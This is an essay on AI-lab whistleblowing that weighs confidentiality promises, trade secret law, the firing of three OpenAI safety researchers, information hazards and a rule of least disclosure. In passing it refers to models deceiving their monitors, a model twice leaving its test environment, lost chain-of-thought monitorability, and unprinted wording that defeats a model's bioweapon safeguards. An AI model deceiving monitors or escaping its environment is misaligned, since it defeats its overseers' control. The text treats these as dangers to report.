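The sources had reasons to hide their names. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. But anonymous sources can still help readers judge them by telling the journalist which events they witnessed, how likely they think a disaster is and how many of their colleagues disagree. They can also identify a test record that an official could demand to see.

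## Confidentiality and trade secrets

The people who told Mills about unreleased models had probably promised to keep such information confidential. AI labs ask new employees to sign confidentiality agreements, which typically cover almost anything they learn at work that the company has not published. An employee who wants to warn the public has to decide how far she is morally bound by this promise, apart from what a court would do if she broke it.

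### Why the promise matters

One reason for an employee to keep her promise of confidentiality is that she made it. The company showed her its test results and training methods because she had agreed not to pass them on, and it paid her to work with them. Someone who found the same documents on a train would have made no such promise. In *Secrets*, Bok says that secrecy is neither good nor bad in itself, but that a pledge of silence adds an obligation to a person's other reasons for discretion.

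Breaking a promise of confidentiality can also be unfair to colleagues and investors. Suppose a lab spends $200 million on experiments before it finds a training method that works. A rival that learns the method can skip the failed experiments. The people who did the work and paid for it lose their advantage, though they may have done nothing wrong.

Companies often add that they own their ideas. This ownership is unlike owning physical property, because a company can still use a method after it leaks. Labs also build on research that other people published for free. The claim is most persuasive as a restatement of the point about fairness, and it covers less than companies may want. For example, a restaurant's owners can fairly expect the chef to keep their recipes secret, but they don't own the fact that a dish made someone ill.

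A worried employee should perhaps care most about how breaking confidentiality affects safety work. An engineer who has misconfigured a test environment is more likely to admit it if she doesn't expect her message to appear in a newspaper. OpenAI probably wouldn't have shown METR its agents' transcripts if it had expected METR to publish them all.

Labs also have to worry about spies. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, the US Justice Department announced in October 2026 that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Five people told reporters that staff had long complained to OpenAI's leaders and board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily obtain its technology. So some of the employees who worried about safety wanted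 more secrecy.

### What overrides the promise

A promise gives the person who receives it a claim on the person who makes it, but it can't cancel the claims of anyone else. If a mechanic promises a car dealer not to mention that a car's brakes are failing, the buyer has not released him from the duty to tell her.

The best-known legal example comes from medicine. In 1969 a patient at a University of California hospital told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but soon let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, even if that means breaking a patient's confidence. Bok, who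 takes professional confidentiality very seriously, likewise thinks it gives way when keeping it would expose innocent people to grave harm.

AI employees can rarely be as sure as that psychologist was about who is in danger or how soon. The case also supports breaking a confidence only as far as necessary. The psychologist could not have justified publishing his patient's whole file. If a model has twice left its test environment, the people at risk may need to know that, but not how the lab trained it.

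Pressure can weaken a promise too, but it must be more than the ordinary pressure of needing a job. Almost everyone who signs an employment contract needs the money, and few contracts would bind anyone if that were enough to cancel them. A company goes beyond ordinary pressure when it threatens a departing employee's vested equity to make her promise silence, as OpenAI did in its old exit papers.

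Ignorance is a more common excuse. A new employee knows she will learn secrets, so finding them interesting doesn't excuse her from keeping them. But she probably expected product plans and training methods, not evidence of a danger to strangers. If the company knew about the danger when she signed and didn't tell her, it has little right to hold her to silence about it. This excuse is weaker for someone who joined an AI lab in late 2026 than in 2018, because by late 2026 even the labs' chief executives were warning the public about the risks of AI.

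Bok also argues that secrecy is harder to justify when powerful people use it. Keeping a diary locked gives its owner little power over anyone, but a company that hides how often its models deceive their monitors decides how much risk other people run and leaves them unable to object. Bok thinks such an organisation should have to show why it needs the secret.

### What trade secret law allows

In American law, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The settings for a training run and records of failed experiments can both qualify. A rival may legally discover the same information independently or by taking apart a product it has bought. But an employee who reveals the secret in breach of her duty may have to pay damages, and if she acted wilfully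 and maliciously, the court can add up to twice that amount as punishment. Confidentiality agreements usually go further and cover information that no competitor would pay for, such as the minutes of an embarrassing meeting.

Companies can also use trade secrecy to resist public oversight. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes how North Carolina required makers of electronic voting machines to deposit their source code with an agent approved by its elections board. Diebold fought the requirement in court in 2005 and eventually left the state rather than hand over its code.

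Congress made an exception for whistleblowers in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), a person is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for revealing a trade secret:

- in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law
- in a document that she files under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding

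An employee who sues her employer for retaliating after she reported a suspected violation can also give the trade secret to her lawyer and use it in that case under seal. Employers have to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements. If it is missing from an employee's agreement, the employer can't recover punitive damages or lawyers' fees from her under the act.

Katyal thinks people have overlooked how useful this immunity could be. A job applicant rejected by a biased algorithm may never find out that an algorithm was involved, so an insider may be the only person who can report the discrimination.

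The immunity does not stop a company from suing. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued an employee, Timothy Loftus, who had taken documents from its offices and given them to his lawyer. Loftus claimed the immunity and asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the case. The judge refused because it was not yet clear what the documents contained or whether Loftus had used them for anything else. The act also does not protect someone who breaks into files she has no right to see. It covers only trade secret claims, so an employer can still fire an employee who discloses a secret, unless a whistleblower statute forbids it, and may try to sue her for breach of contract.

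If the lab that cut its four-week safety test to one week says publicly that the model completed its testing, the evaluator may reasonably suspect that the lab is illegally deceiving customers or investors. She can then show her test plans to a lawyer or a prosecutor. But if the lab openly says that it tested the model for only a week, it may have broken no law. The immunity would then not cover her if she showed the same plans to the same prosecutor, however dangerous she thought the model was. New state laws on AI safety make some broken safety promises illegal, so the immunity would cover some of these disclosures, but not all.

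The immunity never covers disclosing a trade secret to a journalist, the public, or METR, which is not a government agency. This limit makes sense for secrets that would mostly help competitors, but less sense when no official has the power to act and the people in danger could protect themselves if they knew.

### What kind of information it is

Confidentiality restricts employees least when they are only giving their opinions. While Balesni was still at OpenAI, he wrote on social media that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reproduces both posts, neither of which contained information a competitor could use.

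An employee who makes a general claim about risk, such as that her company is finding its newest models harder to monitor, hints at the results of tests that outsiders haven't seen. But she can usually make the claim without disclosing a specific result or method, and the public has a strong interest in hearing it. A company that wants to forbid such statements should have to explain what harm they do.

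Whether safety results should stay confidential is a harder question, because outsiders need them most, but a single alarming result can mislead someone who doesn't know how the lab ran the test. If the company won't publish the result or fix the problem, an employee should normally take it to an official before going to the press. The company has a weaker claim to secrecy if the result contradicts its public statements.

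Technical methods deserve the most protection because competitors want them and the public can rarely use them. An official who needs to understand a method can examine it in private.

A confidential method can itself be the danger. Since late 2024, many models have written out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Balesni and Korbak, with co-authors from several labs, argued in a 2025 paper that companies should preserve this rare chance to see how AI agents make decisions. A model with a different architecture might do more of its reasoning without writing it down. An employee can warn people that a new model shows less of its reasoning than its predecessor did, and leave out how the engineers achieved this, but competitors would still learn from the warning that the idea works.

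### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and a third safety employee, Jasmine Wang, on October 1, 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The *Wall Street Journal* published the fullest account, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

That summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that AI companies should avoid more opaque architectures. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel whose members included Pachocki. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the OpenAI proposal before sending it to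 Greenblatt.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's own messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On September 1 the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report confused. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

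Each of them reports a different explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and never put this in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she lost her job for opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and its IT staff had never acted on her request to remove that access. She also says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive at once.

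On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied leaking to *The Information* and asked OpenAI to bring in outside auditors, as it had promised, make sure people can still monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. They also asked for clear rules about such contacts, so nobody would have to guess what the company permitted.

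OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed on the need for outside assessors and for models that people can monitor. But it said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that they had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, KJZZ reports. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She said Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem.

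### What remains unproved

OpenAI has not said publicly which information the three mishandled or who received it. All three deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any such leak to *The Information*. The disappearing messages make the matter harder to settle because they may have removed evidence of a leak or evidence that there was none. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect a conversation if someone steals the phone.

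The motive for the firings is also in dispute. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning (The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni wrote that the three lost their jobs for putting safety before OpenAI's near-term interests (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin finds the explanations suspicious because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though the three meetings were simultaneous.

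That isn't strong evidence by itself, since one investigation can uncover different offences by different people. OpenAI had also tolerated a good deal of criticism from these researchers, and had trusted Korbak to deal with METR. But a company can find real violations because it searched the phones of people who had become a nuisance. OpenAI has published nothing that would help anyone judge whether it would have fired someone who had broken the same rules but never criticised its plans.

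OpenAI's best excuse for saying so little is that employers normally keep such matters private, and that describing a leaked secret might confirm it. That explains why OpenAI would not publish the details, but not why, by the researchers' account, it never gave them the details in writing. The researchers already know what they did, and Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them. Even he allows for a more innocent explanation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing that it was only a badly run investigation, made worse by paranoia and lack of sleep.

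If the researchers' account is complete, they kept their promise of confidentiality and at most used an unapproved app. A company has good reason to want such conversations where it can check them, but a warning would normally be enough for a first offence. If one of them described a secret architecture to Greenblatt, that would be much harder to defend. Balesni still had people to persuade inside the company, because he could put his case to a board member and a senior executive.

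The search of the phones may also affect other employees. Someone who had used her own phone to consult a lawyer or a regulator, as the trade secret immunity permits, could easily have exposed those messages in such a search. Korbak says former colleagues have told the three that they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns.

The letter from twenty members of Congress, dated October 29, asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. Constantin reports that the lawmakers wanted answers by November 13. They also cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. If this is true, OpenAI's leaders received at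 least one serious internal warning and did not act on it, which strengthens the case for letting employees talk to outside auditors.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, OpenAI had fired another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that OpenAI dismissed him and a teammate, Pavel Izmailov, on the same grounds.

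Aschenbrenner gave his account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had written a memo calling OpenAI's protection against foreign spies inadequate. After a serious security incident, he sent it to some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning. OpenAI later fired him over a different document, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. It contained ideas about preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most work. He said that he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing such drafts was normal at OpenAI. When he asked what was confidential, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him that the security memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had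 led to his dismissal.

In both cases, OpenAI accused safety researchers of mishandling information, and they answered that they had removed the secrets and that the company's real objection was to their warnings. But Aschenbrenner could name the document and the line, so other people can judge the accusation as he describes it. The line, a forecast of when AGI might arrive, is closer to an opinion than to a technical method, and a competitor could do little with it. Unless the document contained something more sensitive, dismissal seems a harsh response. Outsiders can't make even this tentative judgement about the accusation against Balesni, Korbak and Wang.

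### Rules for talking to auditors

Companies could prevent some of these disputes by telling employees in advance what they may share. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR's staff would have "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems. It told its employees to share information with them except in categories it considered especially likely to leak, including model architectures. This rule is clear, but it limits what METR can learn about architectures, the subject that worried Balesni most.

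On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that the assessors have no access to the company's internal chat and can talk only to certain people. All three of the dismissed researchers consider this a retreat from Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

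Under the same terms, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This protects the company from rumours and mistakes, but an employee who saw something that left no record can't count on an auditor to make it public.

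## Information too dangerous to publish

An employee can keep every promise she made to her employer and still do wrong by publishing what she knows. If she finds a prompt that reliably gets her company's model to explain how to make a dangerous virus and posts it online, she wrongs the people who might be infected as a result, even if she never signed a confidentiality agreement. A stranger who came across the same prompt would also have a duty not to share it.

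An AI employee owes it to the public to keep dangerous information secret, so her employer can't release her from that duty. A chief executive can let her publish a trade secret, because the company bears the loss, but he can't permit her to endanger strangers. He also can't create the duty by labeling a document "hazardous" when it would endanger nobody. The duty binds the company too, which shouldn't print dangerous wording in a research paper to show how thorough its tests are.

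### What makes true information hazardous

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition is broad enough to cover a film spoiler, a firm's losses to a better-informed competitor and the harm embarrassing facts do to a reputation. So calling a fact an information hazard doesn't show that anyone should hide it. Bostrom thinks the best response is often to carry on as if the hazard didn't exist, because ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge.

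An AI employee has a duty to the public to withhold information only when it could help cause serious harm to other people. Three of Bostrom's categories of information hazard matter most here.

A *data hazard* is a danger that comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The wording that defeats an AI model's safeguards creates a data hazard, and so do the answers the model then gives. People can understand that the safeguards fail without seeing the wording or the answers.

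An *idea hazard* is a risk that comes from spreading a general idea, even without the details. Learning that something is possible can encourage others to try it. If an employee reveals that her lab has found a far cheaper way to train powerful models, rivals may work out the method, and a less careful company may have such models sooner. But if a rival's gain doesn't make the public less safe, it is only a commercial loss for the lab. A company that cites this hazard to justify secrecy should be able to explain why its rivals would be more dangerous.

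An AI lab should also consider how its own work adds to the hazard. Bostrom describes a country that is far ahead in military technology but can keep its weapons secret for only about one generation. Inventing the next weapon sooner may not increase the country's lead, and may only give both sides more destructive weapons sooner. An AI lab whose ideas soon leak may be in the same position.

An *attention hazard* is the risk created by drawing attention to a dangerous possibility, even one that people already know about. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from and can't easily tell which would work best. Experts who publicly worry about one method help him choose. Similarly, an employee who says that one model is much worse than others at refusing dangerous questions about biology tells him which model to use.

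This is a problem for whistleblowers, because a warning has to draw attention to be useful. But clumsy attempts to suppress information also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 an American magazine, *The Progressive*, asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details of an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials offered to help rewrite the parts they considered secret. The magazine refused, and the government went to court. Judge Robert Warren stopped publication and gave his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979).

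Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement. But he found that the article explained concepts vital to the bomb that were not publicly available, and that it might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive lines of research. He recalled that in the late 1930s French physicists overlooked a seemingly elementary feature of the nuclear chain reaction, and that no other physicist noticed for about a year. In Bostrom's terms, he was worried about an idea hazard as well as a data hazard.

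He also saw no plausible reason why people needed the technical details to debate nuclear weapons. The government wanted to remove only certain passages, so the magazine could still have argued that official secrecy was excessive. An AI employee can usually leave out such details too, because describing a danger seldom requires information that would help someone cause it.

The magazine reasonably answered that it wanted to show that secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security. Its proof was that a freelance writer had worked out the secret from what the magazine said were public sources. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, from the magazine's archive, includes a statement that the basic secret took up only eleven lines of the manuscript. It adds that an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could work it out for themselves.

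However, the magazine could have proved this to such a panel without telling everyone else. Warren offered to appoint five mediators with security clearance: two weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge to lead them. The two sides did not agree to this, and he issued the injunction.

Warren's main argument was the "disparity of risk". A mistaken ban on the article could be corrected later, but mistakenly allowing publication might lead to nuclear annihilation. This argument is too hasty, because Warren compared the worst possible result of publication with a fairly ordinary result of a ban and did not estimate how likely the worst result was. A court could use the same reasoning to suppress almost anything about nuclear weapons.

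The ban also covered more than the dangerous passages, and it didn't last. In a recording from MPR (1979), a public radio network, the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, complained that he could not discuss the article's specific contents or confirm or deny what others had published, which made it hard to explain the case to the public. Other newspapers then printed the secret information, the government gave up, and the article appeared that November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

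Withholding information protects very little once several outsiders can work it out for themselves. An AI employee should therefore ask how much her disclosure would add to what a determined person could already find. It may add a great deal if she works on models that nobody outside the company has seen.

### What Ellsberg held back

Daniel Ellsberg had faced a similar choice eight years earlier with the Pentagon Papers. He gave newspapers only 43 of the study's 47 volumes. The other four covered thirteen major peace contacts and initiatives between 1964 and 1968, and Ellsberg conceded that they were especially sensitive, according to the University of Texas Press. The war was still on, so publishing them could presumably have made foreign go-betweens less willing to help with later talks.

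Ellsberg didn't keep these volumes from everyone. In *Going Underground*, a chapter of his memoir, he recalls giving them to the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1969. When he later supplied the *Washington Post*, people were claiming that the *New York Times* had compromised secret codes by printing cables. Ellsberg was sure this was false, but he and his helpers still spent much of a night cutting out the numbers showing when officials had sent each cable. This deprived the government of an argument without taking anything useful from readers.

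Ellsberg also started with a small audience. He offered the study to several senators and thought of newspapers as a backup. He approached the *Times* in March 1971, when Congress no longer seemed to be an option, as he explains in *Daniel Ellsberg's Relations with Neil Sheehan*. He later regretted the delay. On the day he surrendered to the authorities, he said that some nine thousand more Americans and several hundred thousand people in Indochina had died since he went to the Senate. Earlier publication might not have saved them, but anyone who starts with a small audience should decide in advance how long to wait for it to act.

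Information shared with a few people may also spread further. Ellsberg let Neil Sheehan, a *Times* reporter, read the study and take notes, but told him not to copy it yet. Sheehan waited until Ellsberg was out of town, used a key Ellsberg had given him, and copied everything. By the time Ellsberg agreed to hand over a copy, the *Times* had had one for more than a month. An employee should therefore be very reluctant to give anyone a detail that would be disastrous if that person passed it on.

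### Deadlines in computer security

Computer security researchers have a routine for handling dangerous information, which they call coordinated disclosure. A researcher who discovers a flaw in software privately tells the company that makes it, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce and repair the flaw. She sets a deadline after which she will publish. Project Zero, a team at Google, normally allows 90 days. If all goes well, users can install the repair by the time they hear about the flaw.

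Without a deadline, the company might put off the repair indefinitely, and criminals could find the flaw on their own. If the deadline passes, publication at least lets users protect themselves, for instance by switching the software off. But publication also informs attackers, so the threat of publishing does more good than publishing.

Some dangers in AI can be fixed much as software flaws are, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, or withdraw it. But the company can't take back a model that people have downloaded, and instructions for making a pathogen don't become harmless after 90 days. When a deadline for this kind of danger passes, the employee should disclose that the danger exists but never publish the instructions. Project Zero took a step in this direction in 2025, when it began naming the affected product about a week after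 reporting a flaw to the vendor, while withholding the technical details.

### The rule of least disclosure

These cases suggest a rule of least disclosure, under which an employee reveals only the detail needed, to the smallest audience able to act, and widens the audience only if that one fails. Each extra detail or reader makes misuse more likely, so she needs reason to think that adding one will also make a useful response more likely. An audience fails if it refuses to act, has no power to act, or hasn't acted by a reasonable deadline. Going to a few people first also gives them a chance to catch her mistakes, which offers some protection against the unilateralist's curse.

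A wider audience should normally get less detail. Ellsberg gave the Senate committee more than he gave the newspapers. If officials have ignored someone and she feels that the public won't believe her unless she reveals everything, she can instead show the evidence to an independent expert and ask him to confirm that she is right.

The Federation of American Scientists foresaw this problem in a brief that impressed Warren. The Federation suggested that a technology such as recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, might one day produce both means of destruction whose details nobody should publish and policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss.

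Suppose an AI employee learns that her company's model can be made to help someone build a biological weapon, despite the training and filters meant to prevent it. She first tells the few colleagues who can repair these safeguards. She gives them the exact wording that defeats the safeguards, because they need it, but she doesn't post it in a channel that thousands of employees can read. Since the company can withdraw the model within hours, she can reasonably set a deadline of days.

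If the company does nothing, she goes to an official who can have the model tested. He needs to know which safeguards fail and how often, and he may need to see a demonstration, but she doesn't need to email him the model's answers.

If he also fails to act, she may have to tell the public. She can say that the biological safeguards failed in most of the company's tests and that managers knew and did nothing. She should leave out the wording, the pathogens and the steps in the model's answers.

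Even this statement creates an attention hazard if the public can already use the model. Suppose two people a week try to misuse it and the company would take 50 weeks to repair it without a warning, for a total of 100 attempts. If the warning raises the number to 20 a week but leads to a repair within two weeks, there are only 40 attempts. If the repair takes longer than five weeks, the warning leads to more attempts than silence would have. So she needs some reason to expect a quick repair before she speaks.

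If the company hasn't released the model, outsiders can't misuse it, so the employee can warn the public sooner, while there is still time to stop the release. If people have already downloaded the model, her company may no longer be the right one to warn. Bostrom points out that the genomes of several extremely dangerous pathogens are public and that machines for making DNA are becoming better and easier to obtain. Companies that make DNA to order could check their customers more carefully, so she might do more good by warning them.

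### When the label hides embarrassment

Companies could abuse this limit by calling embarrassing facts hazardous. This is easy when a safeguard fails, because publicizing the failure is both embarrassing and hazardous, and managers may sincerely mistake one concern for the other. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that people with access to secrets value them partly as a source of power.

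Officials added a marking to the Pentagon Papers to signal that disclosing them could cause embarrassment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers*. In court, the government listed eleven secrets whose disclosure it said would harm national security. *National Archives NARA Releases Pentagon Papers 40 Years Later* (Prados, 2011) reports that researchers who compared these claims with the study found them "exceedingly thin even in 1971". In 2003, the government fully declassified the four volumes Ellsberg had withheld, eight years before it did the same for the volumes that Americans had long been able to buy in bookshops.

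A company should not be the only judge of whether its information is too dangerous to publish. An independent recipient, such as an official or an outside evaluator, can review the information and ask the company how a stranger could use it to hurt someone. If the company can't describe a way, its claim of danger is probably wrong. If it can, the recipient can still ask whether removing a few details would make the information safe to publish, as the government proposed with Morland's article.

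Independent experts may disagree. Warren considered appointing a panel to advise him on the danger but decided it would only add to the opinions he already had. Evaluators who depend on a company for access may also be reluctant to contradict it. But an employee doesn't need all the experts to agree, as long as she gets an opinion from someone who understands the danger and has nothing to lose if the company looks bad.

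## The right to warn: the 2024 letter and the law since

Employees who want to warn others must be free to take their evidence to officials or outside experts, and to criticise their company if nobody acts. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI routinely signed away some of that freedom.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that the promise lasted for life and covered even criticism based on publicly known facts. The agreement also required employees to keep its existence secret, and they risked losing their vested equity if they refused to sign. OpenAI seems to have used this threat since 2017, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

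Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI for two years, mostly on forecasting, when he resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to develop AGI responsibly. He refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement OpenAI gave departing employees. In May he wrote on LessWrong, an internet forum, that the equity he had given up was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Journalists estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He risked it to remain free to criticise the company later, although he didn't yet know what he would want to say and was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

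More than 500 people may have signed such agreements. Everyone who signed promised to keep the terms secret, so years of resignations had not made them public, and only someone who refused to sign was free to describe them.

Vox published the terms on May 17. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, AIWI reports, and the next day Altman promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then reported that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had known about it and signed off on it. OpenAI dropped the promise of silence from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had made the same promise to them. Anthropic removed similar terms from its severance agreements and said it would not enforce them in agreements already signed.

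OpenAI's promise covered Kokotajlo's equity, so his refusal may now look less risky than it was. When he refused, he had no reason to expect the company to give in.

The companies changed their contracts because of bad publicity, but LawAI notes that the law allowing the old ones did not change. American courts generally let adults sign away their rights unless the contract violates an important public policy. A court might well refuse to enforce a lifelong promise of silence against a whistleblower, but few employees would risk their savings on that possibility.

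### The letter of June 4, 2024

Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee, organised the open letter that thirteen people published that June. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, represented the group without charge. TIME reports that eleven of the signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

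In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak obligations to tell governments what they know about risks. They argued that until governments oversee these companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them accountable. But broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company that may be ignoring those concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks "are not yet regulated".

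The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the public and the same three recipients, provided that they protect trade secrets.
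4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had largely conceded the letter's principle on non-disparagement before the letter appeared. A company that adopts the principle gives up little except control over what former employees say. The principle protects only vested equity, so a company could comply fully and still exclude a critic from the next grant of shares.

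The anonymous process is hard to provide. "Verifiably" means that employees can check that the company has no way to trace them, so a hotline that merely promises discretion is not enough. But if only three people saw a test result, a report describing it will narrow the suspects to those three, however good the software is. Letting employees report to regulators and an outside organisation as well as the board makes the process more useful, because the board may have approved the decision that worries them.

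The labs already tolerate public warnings like Hubinger's. The principle of open criticism would commit them to this in writing, which would mainly help employees who are easier to replace than he is.

The last principle went furthest, because it covered confidential information. But the signatories agreed that nobody should release such information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to keep the freedom to go to the public.

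### Achiam's objection

Joshua Achiam, a researcher who worked on safety at OpenAI, objected that such a policy would in effect let staff disclose confidential information at their own discretion. The objection was serious because an AI lab has hundreds or thousands of employees, and the most alarmed of them could decide for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse. The principle on open criticism makes an exception for trade secrets, but the one on confidential information doesn't.

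LawAI favours stronger protection for whistleblowers but has a similar worry about overly broad laws. If a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could hire a rival's employee and have her bring the rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Under the letter's proposal, employees must try the proper channels first, once these exist. This removes much of the discretion Achiam feared, but somebody still has to decide whether a process is adequate and whether it has failed. Leaving that decision to each employee would restore her discretion after a short delay, while a company is unlikely to conclude that its own process has failed. The independent organisation that the signatories wanted could decide instead, for instance by confirming that it had received a serious concern and that the company had not dealt with it by an agreed date.

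The answer is weakest when a company has no adequate process. In that case, the signatories would let an employee take confidential information straight to the public, even if she could have shown it to a member of Congress. They could have asked only that, until the company creates such a process, employees be free to give confidential evidence to officials and to warn the public in general terms. That would have met most of Achiam's objection and still let the public know that something was wrong.

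In response to the letter, OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She pointed to a new safety committee and a hotline that let employees report concerns anonymously at any hour. The hotline gave staff part of what the signatories wanted, but it did not connect them with a regulator or an independent expert. Ziegler told CNN that outsiders could hardly tell how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments. Google DeepMind made no public comment, according to TIME.

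### A complaint about securities law

In July 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that protects investors. An SEC rule bars companies from obstructing reports of possible securities law violations. OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to seek permission before raising concerns with regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports. Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements, and Republican Senator Chuck Grassley asked him how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities. The SEC has not announced any action.

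Even a complete victory would have helped only employees whose concern involved investors. A lab may be breaking securities law if it hides a dangerous test result from its shareholders, but it probably isn't if it describes the danger accurately in its prospectus and continues the work.

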